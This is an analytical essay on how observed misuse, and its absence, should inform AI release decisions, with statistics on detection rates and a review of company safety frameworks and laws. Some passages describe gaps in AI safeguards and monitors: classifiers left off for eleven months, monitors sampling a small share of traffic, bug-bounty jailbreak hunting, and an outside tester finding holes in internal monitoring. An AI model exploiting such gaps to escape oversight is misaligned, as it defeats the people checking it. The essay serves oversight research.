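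How researchers choose cases also matters. Hughes and colleagues had a language model pick out threads about AI-assisted coding and hacking. About 80 percent of its choices were relevant, but the researchers found that these threads alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because random samples contained far more varied and mundane activity. Threat intelligence reports usually have no random sample to compare with their chosen cases. The researchers add that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon and seldom publish their data.

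Anthropic counts what people did with the model, while Hughes and colleagues ask whether it changed who can commit a crime and how much they earn. Most of the banned accounts that Anthropic studied had used Claude to develop malware, but on a forum the same activity can look like a programmer who used to copy code from a website and now works somewhat faster. Estimating uplift for a release decision requires the kind of evidence that Hughes and colleagues look for, but a single serious case of the kind Anthropic counts may matter more than many unprofitable scams.

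A third approach compares crime before and after a release. One such study, which Hughes and colleagues mention, found more abusive internet addresses and more reports of cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT appeared. This method can detect harm even if nobody recognizes that AI was involved. But it cannot by itself separate the effect of ChatGPT from other changes after November 2022, including changes in the price of cryptocurrency.

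Silence on the forums is also hard to interpret. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were bringing hackers large gains, somebody would be selling tutorials and tools, as happened with earlier techniques. This argument is persuasive for beginners, who trade tips to win status, but less so for a gang that has found something profitable and wants no competitors. RAND's later exercises, in which Claude Code needed almost no hacking knowledge from its user, suggest that the capability existed before most forum users learned to profit from it.

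The forum study is more reassuring about the next closed model than about the next open one. A company that keeps its weights private can keep fixing jailbreaks, which the study suggests is worth doing. Poor quality was the main obstacle for forum users who tried downloaded models, and a stronger open-weight release would remove it.

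## What it means when no misuse has been seen

A developer about to release a stronger model can sometimes report that it has found no misuse of the current one. In 2019, OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of anyone misusing GPT-2. Such a report is reassuring only if the developer would probably have noticed any misuse.

### How much silence should change a belief

Suppose there are 200 releases. In 100 of them, somebody is using the model for a particular harm, such as breaking into hospital computer systems, and in the other 100 nobody is. A developer with a detection rate of 90 percent finds the misuse in 90 of the first 100 releases. It finds nothing in the other 10, or in the 100 releases without misuse. Of the 110 releases where it finds nothing, 10 (about 9 percent) involve misuse. If the detection rate is only 20 percent, the developer finds nothing in 180 releases,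 and 80 of those (about 44 percent) involve misuse.

The general formula is an application of Bayes' theorem. Let $p$ be the probability of misuse before anyone looks (the prior) and $d$ the probability that the developer would notice it. Then

$$P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

The numerator of the fraction is the probability that misuse happened and went unnoticed. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that no misuse happened, assuming that investigators never confirm a case that didn't happen.

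| Probability of misuse beforehand | After silence, if $d$ is 20% | If $d$ is 50% | If $d$ is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 47% |

When no misuse has been seen, two people can therefore reasonably disagree about a release because they started with different priors. If the detection rate is 20 percent, seeing no misuse should not change either person's mind much.

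Evidence that a misuse is plausible and that the model performs well at it can set the initial estimate of risk. Observed misuse then raises that estimate, and its absence lowers it. Goldstein and Sastry warn that a model that fails a test may still have the capability, because the testers may not have found the right prompt. In one study, adding "Take a deep breath" to the prompt improved a model's performance. An initial estimate based on failed tests can therefore be too low, just as a clean record can be too reassuring, because in both cases people may have missed something.

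The detection rate is harder to establish. Goldstein and Sastry pointed out in 2024 that no third party verifies whether AI companies catch particular kinds of misuse. After incidents in Anthropic's test environments, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked the company whether anyone had collected the network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. A developer that reports no misuse should be able to answer both questions.

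### How many campaigns silence allows

A release decision usually depends on how much misuse there is, and not just on whether there is any. Suppose that $n$ separate campaigns are under way and that the developer has the same chance $d$ of noticing each one. If its successes and failures are independent, the probability that it notices none of them is

$$(1-d)^n$$

If each misuse campaign has a 10 percent chance of being detected, the probability of missing all of them is 5.2 percent for 28 campaigns and 4.7 percent for 29. At 95 percent confidence, finding no misuse is therefore compatible with up to 28 campaigns.

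| Chance of noticing each campaign | Most campaigns compatible with silence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 298 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 1 |

When $d$ is small, the limit is close to $3/d$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call a simpler version of this shortcut the rule of three. If none of $N$ patients has a certain side effect, the true rate is probably no higher than about $3/N$.

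The rule of three assumes that doctors recognize the side effect whenever it occurs. If investigators recognize misuse only with probability $d$, the limit becomes

$$r \le \frac{3}{N d}$$

Suppose a developer examines a random sample of 10,000 of its 10 million accounts and finds nothing wrong. If its investigators never miss anything, no more than about 0.03 percent of accounts are malicious, or 3,000 in total. If they recognize only a fifth of malicious accounts, the limit rises to 15,000.

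The detection rate also depends on how much traffic a monitor reads. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report of the same name, lists the shares of internal traffic that Anthropic's monitors sampled, including 0.2 percent for one category. At that rate, even a perfect monitor would catch only one in 500 incidents confined to a single request, so finding none would be compatible with about 1,500 such incidents. These monitors look for models misbehaving inside the company, but sampling customers' requests would limit detection in the same way.

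People outside the company know even less, since they learn of a case only if the company both detects it and publishes it. If a company catches half of all campaigns and publishes a fifth of those it catches, the public has a 10 percent chance of hearing about any one of them. A lack of public reports is then consistent with up to 28 campaigns, while a lack of detections within the company is consistent with only up to 4. Anthropic published its biology cases in September but had known about the chikungunya application since May. For about four months, the lack of public reports of possible bioweapons misuse partly reflected when Anthropic chose to publish.

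### When the sums mislead

The limit of 28 campaigns is valid only if each campaign has an independent chance of being detected. If all the campaigns use the same method, and there is a 10 percent probability that the monitor cannot detect it, then the probability of seeing no misuse is at least 10 percent however many campaigns there are. The developer therefore cannot rule out any number of campaigns at 95 percent confidence.

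In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that its biology classifiers had not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Around 50,000 people had produced about 133 million exchanges there. The setting that turned off blocking had also turned off the recording of flags, so the absence of flags did not show whether anyone had misused the models.

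While the gap was still open, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the danger as very low. It has since raised that rating to low and admitted that it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. It also concluded that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely, which is right, because a company that has found one gap by accident should expect more.

An average detection rate can also hide large differences between offenders. Suppose that 20 amateur campaigns each have a 50 percent chance of being detected and five professional ones each have a 5 percent chance. The average is 41 percent. A developer that applied this average to the professionals would estimate the chance of missing all five at about 7 percent, when it is actually about 77 percent. The developer would probably also detect about ten of the amateur campaigns, which might make its monitoring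 seem effective.

Goldstein and Sastry describe a selection effect. If undetected cases of misuse differ systematically from detected ones, any analysis of the detected ones will be biased. They cite research on cyberattack databases, which have the same problem, and where collecting more public cases doesn't reliably fix it because the secret cases may be different. This bias probably affects the most worrying misuse of AI most, since a state agency has more to hide than a teenager and more resources to hide it. In Anthropic's September report, affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. They were not especially careful, and one exposed his own server address and several passwords.

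The length of a clean record matters because most campaigns run for a while before anyone notices them. Suppose that discovery takes six months on average and is equally likely on each day that a campaign remains undiscovered. A campaign that begins on the day of a release then has a 28 percent chance of being discovered within 60 days. If campaigns begin at random times during those 60 days, their average chance of being discovered by day 60 falls to about 15 percent. A developer that reports no misuse after two months should therefore assume it would have found only about 15 percent of the campaigns begun since the release, even if its monitoring would eventually catch nearly all of them.

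A clean record is least useful for predicting misuse of a new model when the current model is too weak for the feared use. Anthropic did not train its Mythos-class models, which include Fable and Mythos, to predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, but according to its announcement of Fable 5, they outperformed specialized protein models at this task. The skill is useful in gene therapy and could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Years of clean logs from older models would not have shown how people would use it.

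Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking forecasters when later models will become useful for a given harm. They concede that the record of such forecasts is mixed. Experts significantly underestimated progress on a well-known mathematics test, and a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers found that most papers had a success rate below 50 percent. Forecasts may still be better than assuming that the next model will attract the same people as the current one.

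### Ways to estimate the detection rate

In the experiments on artificial attacks, the better monitors with memory caught roughly two thirds to seven eighths of the attacks. A developer needs to measure this rate for its own service, using its own investigators and the kinds of misuse it is worried about.

The developer could plant test accounts, on which employees or hired testers would carry out realistic harmful tasks without warning the investigators, and count how many the investigators caught. If they caught 12 of 40, the detection rate would be about 30 percent, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 17 to 47 percent. Finding no misuse would then lower a 50 percent prior probability of misuse to somewhere between 35 and 45 percent. Even with a range that wide, the test would show that finding no misuse was only weak evidence that none had occurred.

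Planted accounts test only the attacks that the testers think of. People who work for the company tend to imitate attacks it already knows about, and they may not think to hide among a stolen key's legitimate traffic. Outsiders can help. According to the blog's commentary on the risk report, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has fixed. An outside organization could test a developer's monitoring of its customers in the same way and publish the share of its planted accounts that the developer caught.

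A developer can also run a new detector over old logs. If the old monitor found 30 cases and the new one finds another 20 in the same records, the old monitor caught at most 60 percent of the cases, and less if both missed some. A developer that deletes most records after 30 days can do this only for the past month.

Anthropic still had the transcripts from the contractor platforms, so it could search them. The Next Web reports that the company had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or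 bad purposes.

This is much better evidence than eleven months without flags, but the red-teaming transcripts deserved more attention. Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Such a person's requests would have looked like everyone else's work. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378, finding nothing concerning in them is compatible with up to 34 concerning transcripts in the full set.

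Anthropic could have used the same transcripts to test the search for misuse. The red-teamers had written dangerous requests on purpose, so the share of those requests that Sonnet 5 flagged would directly estimate its detection rate. Anthropic would then know how much to trust the search of everyone else's conversations.

Cases that outsiders report first are another source of evidence, but a low share of them can mean either that the company catches most cases itself or that outsiders catch hardly any. In Anthropic's September report, two of the nine influence operations, or 22 percent, were found through outside tips. If a company catches 40 percent of all cases and outsiders independently catch 25 percent, then 27 percent of known cases will be known only from outsiders. The share is about the same if the company catches 4 percent and outsiders catch 1.6 percent.

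To tell these situations apart, the developer has to know how many cases both sides found. Biologists use this idea, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose a developer finds 40 misuse campaigns, outsiders find 25, and 10 of the campaigns are on both lists. The developer found 10 of the outsiders' 25 cases, or 40 percent. If it found 40 percent of all cases, the total is

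$$N = \frac{40 \times 25}{10} = 100$$

The two lists together contain 55 different campaigns, which leaves about 45 that nobody has found. The estimated total of about 100 is rough because so few cases appear on both lists. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval for the total of about 60 to 130.

Anthropic already has material for two such lists, because its investigators get leads from the company's own tools and staff and from partners and public sources. The method works only if both lists cover the same period and the same kind of misuse, and if the developer can tell when two reports describe the same campaign. The developer and outsiders must also find cases independently. If outsiders tip off the developer about five campaigns and it adds them to its own list, it will seem to have found 45, with 15 on both lists, and the estimate will fall from 100 to 75. To avoid this,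 the developer should count only the campaigns it knew about before the tip.

Careless offenders cause a similar error, since both sides catch them easily, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If there were another 400 campaigns so well hidden that neither side ever found one, the 40, 25 and 10 would not change, and the estimate would still be 100 when the truth was 500. But if the developer finds mostly hackers and outsiders find mostly fake news sites, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high, so it makes sense to count each kind of misuse separately.

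Capture-recapture also fails when neither side has found anything, because the formula then divides zero by zero. A developer whose newest model has no known misuse would have to estimate the detection rate from an older model and judge whether that rate still applies. Planted accounts avoid this problem, so they are the better method for a new release.

### The clean record of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's September report says the company found no malicious hacking activity on Claude Fable or Mythos. The statement appears in a discussion of selected cases, so it could mean that investigators found no such activity anywhere, or only that none of the operations they chose to describe used these models. The second reading would make it much weaker evidence. Even under the first, the lack of findings could have several explanations, with different implications for the next release.

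Chance alone is not a good explanation for seeing no misuse. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that a government-ordered interruption began on June 12 and that Fable returned on July 1, so customers could use Fable 5 for roughly 64 of the 83 days before version 5.1. The 832 hacking accounts in Anthropic's earlier study came from a single year, or about 146 per 64 days. If Fable 5 had attracted even a tenth of that hacking, Anthropic would eventually have documented around 15 accounts, though some of them may not have come to light by the end of August.

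Strong safeguards probably explain much of the absence of observed misuse. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on hacking tasks, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. Participants in a bug bounty program did try, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks forbidden requests in general. By the rule of three, people of their skill would need at least 330 hours on average to find one. More skilled attackers may need less time, since the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief initial test.

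The best evidence for the safeguards is Zhipu's failed attempt to extract Fable's hacking skills. This is more informative than seeing no misuse, because Anthropic could observe both the attempt and its failure. But Zhipu's distillation work involved millions of exchanges, so the case is weaker evidence that Anthropic would notice one careful hacker.

The safeguards may also affect how Anthropic counts misuse. When Fable's classifiers detect a request related to hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. A hacker who chose Fable could spend the whole session talking to Opus. If Anthropic records misuse under the model that gave the answer, it would count some attempts to misuse Fable as misuse of Opus.

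A more serious problem is that Fable helps only with requests that get past the classifiers. Successful misuse has therefore already looked harmless to one automatic system, and it may look harmless to the next as well. Suppose Anthropic's other checks would notice 80 percent of all hacking attempts but only 20 percent of those that the classifiers let through. The 20 percent rate is the one that applies to successful misuse. If the probability that such misuse had occurred was 50 percent before the checks, finding none would lower it only to 44 percent.

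Restricted access explains the absence of observed misuse of Mythos 5 more than safeguards do. The model lacks Fable's hacking safeguards, but at its launch Anthropic offered it only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Few of them are likely to be criminals, so the probability of misuse was low before anyone checked the logs. If it was 2 percent and monitoring had a 50 percent chance of detecting misuse, finding none lowers it to about 1 percent, so nearly all of the reassurance comes from the choice of customers.

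The restriction has also failed at least once. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had obtained an API key through a flaw in a vendor's platform. According to The Next Web, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version, for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken the model's weights or customer data. But its own monitoring had not flagged the unauthorized use of one of its most closely guarded models.

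When no misuse of Fable has been seen, poor detection is a weaker explanation than it would be for older models, because of the 30-day retention rule. The blog's commentary notes that the company had caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests over time. That ability may shrink. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a substitute for the retention rule with version 5.1 and says it can still police malicious use. Until somebody tests that claim with planted accounts, an absence of detected misuse in autumn 2026 will be harder to interpret than one in the summer.

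The short exposure is a more serious limitation. If campaigns take six months on average to discover, one that began at a random time in Fable 5's 64 days had about a 16 percent chance of being discovered by the end of that period. Finding none is then compatible with up to 17 successful campaigns. The record is good evidence that hacking with Fable had not become common by the end of August, and it supports keeping Fable on sale with its classifiers in place. It gives almost no support for offering Mythos to the public, because the people most likely to misuse Mythos have never had access to it.

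## Conditions developers and laws have set for stopping a release

In August 2019, OpenAI set a condition for reversing its GPT-2 release plan, then watched for misuse before deciding on the final release. Later company policies are much longer, but most of their conditions depend on what a model can do in tests.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes, published the smallest and held back the rest, fearing that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Researchers at Cornell University later asked people how credible they found text from the three larger models.

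| Parameters | Released in 2019 | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | Not given |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

When OpenAI released the third GPT-2 model, it said it planned to release the largest in a few months, but that a partner's findings or "malicious usage of our 774M model, could change this." *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report, said more firmly that misuse in the wild "will affect the timing" of release decisions. That statement appeared in an update published with the largest model, when OpenAI had no GPT-2 release left to delay.

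Neither statement specified how much or what kind of misuse would matter, who had to find it, or by when. It was unclear whether one spam campaign would be enough, or whether a newspaper's account would count before OpenAI had confirmed it. Nor did OpenAI say whether it would delay a release by a month or cancel it.

Anyone could download the models, so OpenAI could not observe their use directly. It monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements, and consulted security experts and defense and intelligence officials. It sorted possible offenders into three tiers: people with little skill, people able to build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers.

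Evidence about the first two tiers came from public forums, where people had discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and those involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues found no direct misuse there and only a few explicit plans for it. They considered state-sponsored groups most likely to have both the means and the motive, but found them hard to observe, and OpenAI could not devote significant resources to countering them. The researchers also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

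Four partner institutions also studied the models. Cornell studied how easily machine-written disinformation fooled people, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect the models' text after they had received further training. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism trained GPT-2 on extremist writing from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and got it to produce consistent propaganda for each.

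OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings could change its release plan. The Middlebury researchers then demonstrated a way for extremists to misuse the model, and OpenAI released the largest version anyway. That may have been the right decision, since the researchers had shown that this misuse was plausible but had not caught any extremists doing it. But nobody could check the decision against OpenAI's condition, because OpenAI had never specified which findings would change the plan.

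When OpenAI announced the final release, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. The statement is believable for amateurs who plan in public but much weaker for state agencies, which OpenAI had barely been able to watch. Misuse of the 774-million-parameter model also had little time to come to light, because the last two releases were about eleven weeks apart. If a misuse campaign takes six months on average to discover, about 18 percent of those begun in that period would have been discovered before it ended.

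Detectors of machine-written text were not accurate enough to replace monitoring users. In August, OpenAI estimated that a practical detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. The detector it published in November was about 95 percent accurate on text from the largest model. If 1 percent of online articles were machine-written, about 16 percent of the articles flagged by a 95 percent accurate detector would actually be machine-written, compared with about 91 percent for a detector that was 99.9 percent accurate.

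The Middlebury researchers found that a weak detector is more useful for identifying suspicious accounts than for judging individual posts. An existing program recognized only a small percentage of their machine-written propaganda, but it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. A similar program that recognized 1 percent of machine-written texts would have about a 95 percent chance of flagging at least one of 300 machine-written posts from the same account, which could justify investigating that account.

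OpenAI was also losing control over whether such a model would be available. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student at the Technical University of Munich decided not to publish his version after discussing it with researchers, while students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that withholding the largest model would not keep its capabilities from motivated people. The replications reduced the marginal risk of releasing it, and would have even if OpenAI had found some misuse.

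OpenAI also counted the Cornell scores in favor of release, because the largest model scored only 0.19 points higher for credibility than the August model. It scored 0.84 points higher than the May model. The final step looked small because OpenAI had already raised the baseline by releasing the August model. A developer can make almost any model look safe this way if it takes enough steps, though this doesn't mean the last release was a mistake.

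### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's conditions for delaying a release depend largely on its competitors. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, contains two commitments to "delay AI development and deployment." Both apply only to models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that are dramatically accelerating AI progress.

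Anthropic would delay in two cases. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it would delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

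Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind. In that situation, and in all others, Anthropic promises only that it would "strongly consider pausing" if that would make its models safer. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It has since done so, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

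Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy's first version committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organization. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

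It reasoned that risk to the world depends on every developer. If one company stops while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers may set the pace. This argument has some merit, but it makes the commitment depend on facts that outsiders cannot easily check. Williams and colleagues doubted that a company can usually verify a competitor's safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies.

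None of these clauses mentions observed misuse. If Anthropic confirmed that someone had used Fable to make a dangerous virus, the policy would not require it to delay the next model. The case would still matter because the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A confirmed attack would badly damage that argument. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but says it can't guarantee that it will.

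A misuse finding would also belong in Anthropic's risk reports, which must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. When a report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the trust that oversees the company must also approve it.

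Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. It must publish an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, but not if it discovers misuse of an existing one. At Fable's pace, two new versions could go on sale between full reports.

The policy may become stricter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the pace of development (Amodei, 2026). He writes that the company has already taken voluntary steps in this direction and hopes "to formalize" them over time.

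### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has clearer stopping points, which also depend on capability. It defines two levels, High and the more dangerous Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research.

OpenAI will not release a model that reaches its High level in biology until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at that level could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. The company can then resume development, but must meet that standard as it continues.

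OpenAI's framework aims to prevent severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage of at least several hundred billion dollars. Almost no documented misuse comes close. Losses reported in 2025 FBI complaints that mentioned AI totaled $893 million, less than half a percent of $200 billion. Losses from ordinary fraud could therefore grow a hundredfold without meeting OpenAI's definition.

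OpenAI's framework does not cover influence operations. The company removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025 and now deals with influence operations through its usage rules and investigations. Neither the fake news it worried about in 2019 nor the Russian campaign it rated Category 5 in 2026 would meet any of the framework's conditions for stopping a release.

Observed misuse can still affect a release through OpenAI's clause on safeguards. If the company finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected," it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI may claim that its monitors will catch malicious users before they cause an unacceptable amount of harm. If a hacker used a model undetected for nine months, that would be good evidence against the claim, although it wouldn't show that the model was more capable than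 the company thought.

The clause requires a review, which doesn't have to end in a halt. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for more tests, recommend stronger safeguards or conclude that the existing ones are adequate. It tries to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, and the company's leaders can reject them.

OpenAI argues that past releases help developers understand existing risks, but that a new kind of catastrophe may require strong safeguards before it has ever happened. This is a good reason not to wait for evidence of misuse when a model could help cause a pandemic. It is less convincing for fraud and influence operations, where harm builds up gradually and a developer could learn from early cases.

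The framework also lets OpenAI change its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Even with these limits, a competitor's behavior could weaken a condition that seemed fixed when OpenAI announced it.

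OpenAI expected to revise the 2025 text further before any model reached the Critical level. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the first model to reach that level, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* announced that the company was developing another framework for the evidence it should have before continuing certain kinds of training.

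OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence about Astra as adding urgency to OpenAI's work on monitoring and containing models throughout training. No clause had specified a number of incidents that would require this response. A company can respond to events its rules did not anticipate, but outsiders can't know in advance which events it will consider serious enough to act on.

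### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies as they stood in December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only the policy of Cohere, a Canadian developer, had neither. The count includes Anthropic's older policy, which contained the promise the company has since replaced.

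Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model without protective measures "may pose heightened risk of severe harm." A model reaches the lowest biological and chemical level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. That harm is measured against a world without generative AI, so heavy misuse of today's chatbots does not raise the baseline for judging the next one.

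In its framework, Meta promised that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. That threshold was hard to reach because the model had to "uniquely enable" one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios. If another company's model already gave the same help, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable the scenario, even if people were misusing both.

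xAI's framework relied more than most on numerical test results. It described thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize," which leaves open whether it will. The framework also provided for temporarily shutting down a system if keeping it running would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. Among the five companies' conditions, this one comes closest to a response to real use, but it concerns a system already in operation and requires the company to foresee a catastrophe.

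| Developer and version | Decisive words | What triggers the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "delay AI development and deployment" | Capability, combined with competitors' progress or safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "halt further development" | Capability at the Critical level, until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, as of December 2025 | "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" | Capability without adequate safeguards |
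| Meta, as of December 2025 | "we will stop development" | Assessed capability whose risk Meta cannot reduce |
| xAI, as of December 2025 | "may utilize" | Test results, or an expected catastrophe for a running system |

Capability tests have an advantage in release decisions because developers can run them on a new model before anyone else has it, while evidence of misuse nearly always concerns an older model. But a policy based only on capability gives little guidance once tests have shown that a model is dangerous and the company has released it behind safeguards. The main question is then whether those safeguards work against real people, and observed misuse is some of the best evidence on that.

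### Limits that companies have not defined

To decide whether misuse is serious enough to stop a release, a company has to know how much risk it will accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm it will accept.

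Stelling and colleagues also describe how such a limit should work. A company chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for its safeguards. If the danger passes one threshold, the safeguards must reach another, and if they cannot, the company pauses. Most policies instead used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them, so two executives could read the same threat intelligence report, reach opposite conclusions, and both claim to be following the policy.

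Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 51 percent. Companies could therefore improve much by copying one another, so the low scores are not just a result of comparing a young industry with nuclear power.

The researchers found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing, and often didn't make clear who could veto a release. Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. This is a serious weakness in guarding against misuse, because people often find uses the developer never thought to test, as they did when they combined Stable Diffusion with DreamBooth.

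The study graded written commitments, so a company could act more or less carefully than its score suggests. It also came out before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. But vague wording is a problem even for a careful company, because if it releases a model after finding some misuse, nobody outside can tell whether it applied its standard or lowered it.

### Public rules

Governments have mostly built on these company policies. The table gives the position in December 2026.

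| Rule | Status | Duty to report harm | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's misuse guidance | Voluntary | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Duties for large general models since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The European Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to show compliance | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Signatories agree to hold back models whose risk is unacceptable |
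| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None, but fines for violations |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Within 72 hours | None, but fines for violations |

NIST, the US standards agency, published drafts of its guidance on misuse in July 2024 and January 2025. It advises developers to estimate how people might misuse a model, make sure they have managed this risk before release, and collect and respond to evidence of misuse afterwards. This is close to the logic of a staged release, but each developer chooses its own limit, and the guidance is voluntary.

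The EU's AI Act gives a public authority much more power. Developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm must track and report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition depends on harm that has happened, so a foiled attempt to get help with a weapon would not obviously qualify, even though it might reveal more about the next model than many reported incidents.

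Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An independent scientific panel can also alert the Commission's AI Office to a concrete risk, so a case could begin with researchers outside the company. The Act does not specify how much misuse would require the Commission to act. A recall also could not retrieve open weights that people had already downloaded.

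The EU code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. As METR quotes it, signatories must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They may add other measures, such as estimates of risk, so a developer could include observed misuse in its levels but doesn't have to. Signatories agree not to proceed when they judge the risk unacceptable, though they largely set the criteria themselves. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act still applies to the company.

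California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. It is much harder to prove that a company failed to "strongly consider" something than to prove that it broke a promise to halt at a measurable threshold.

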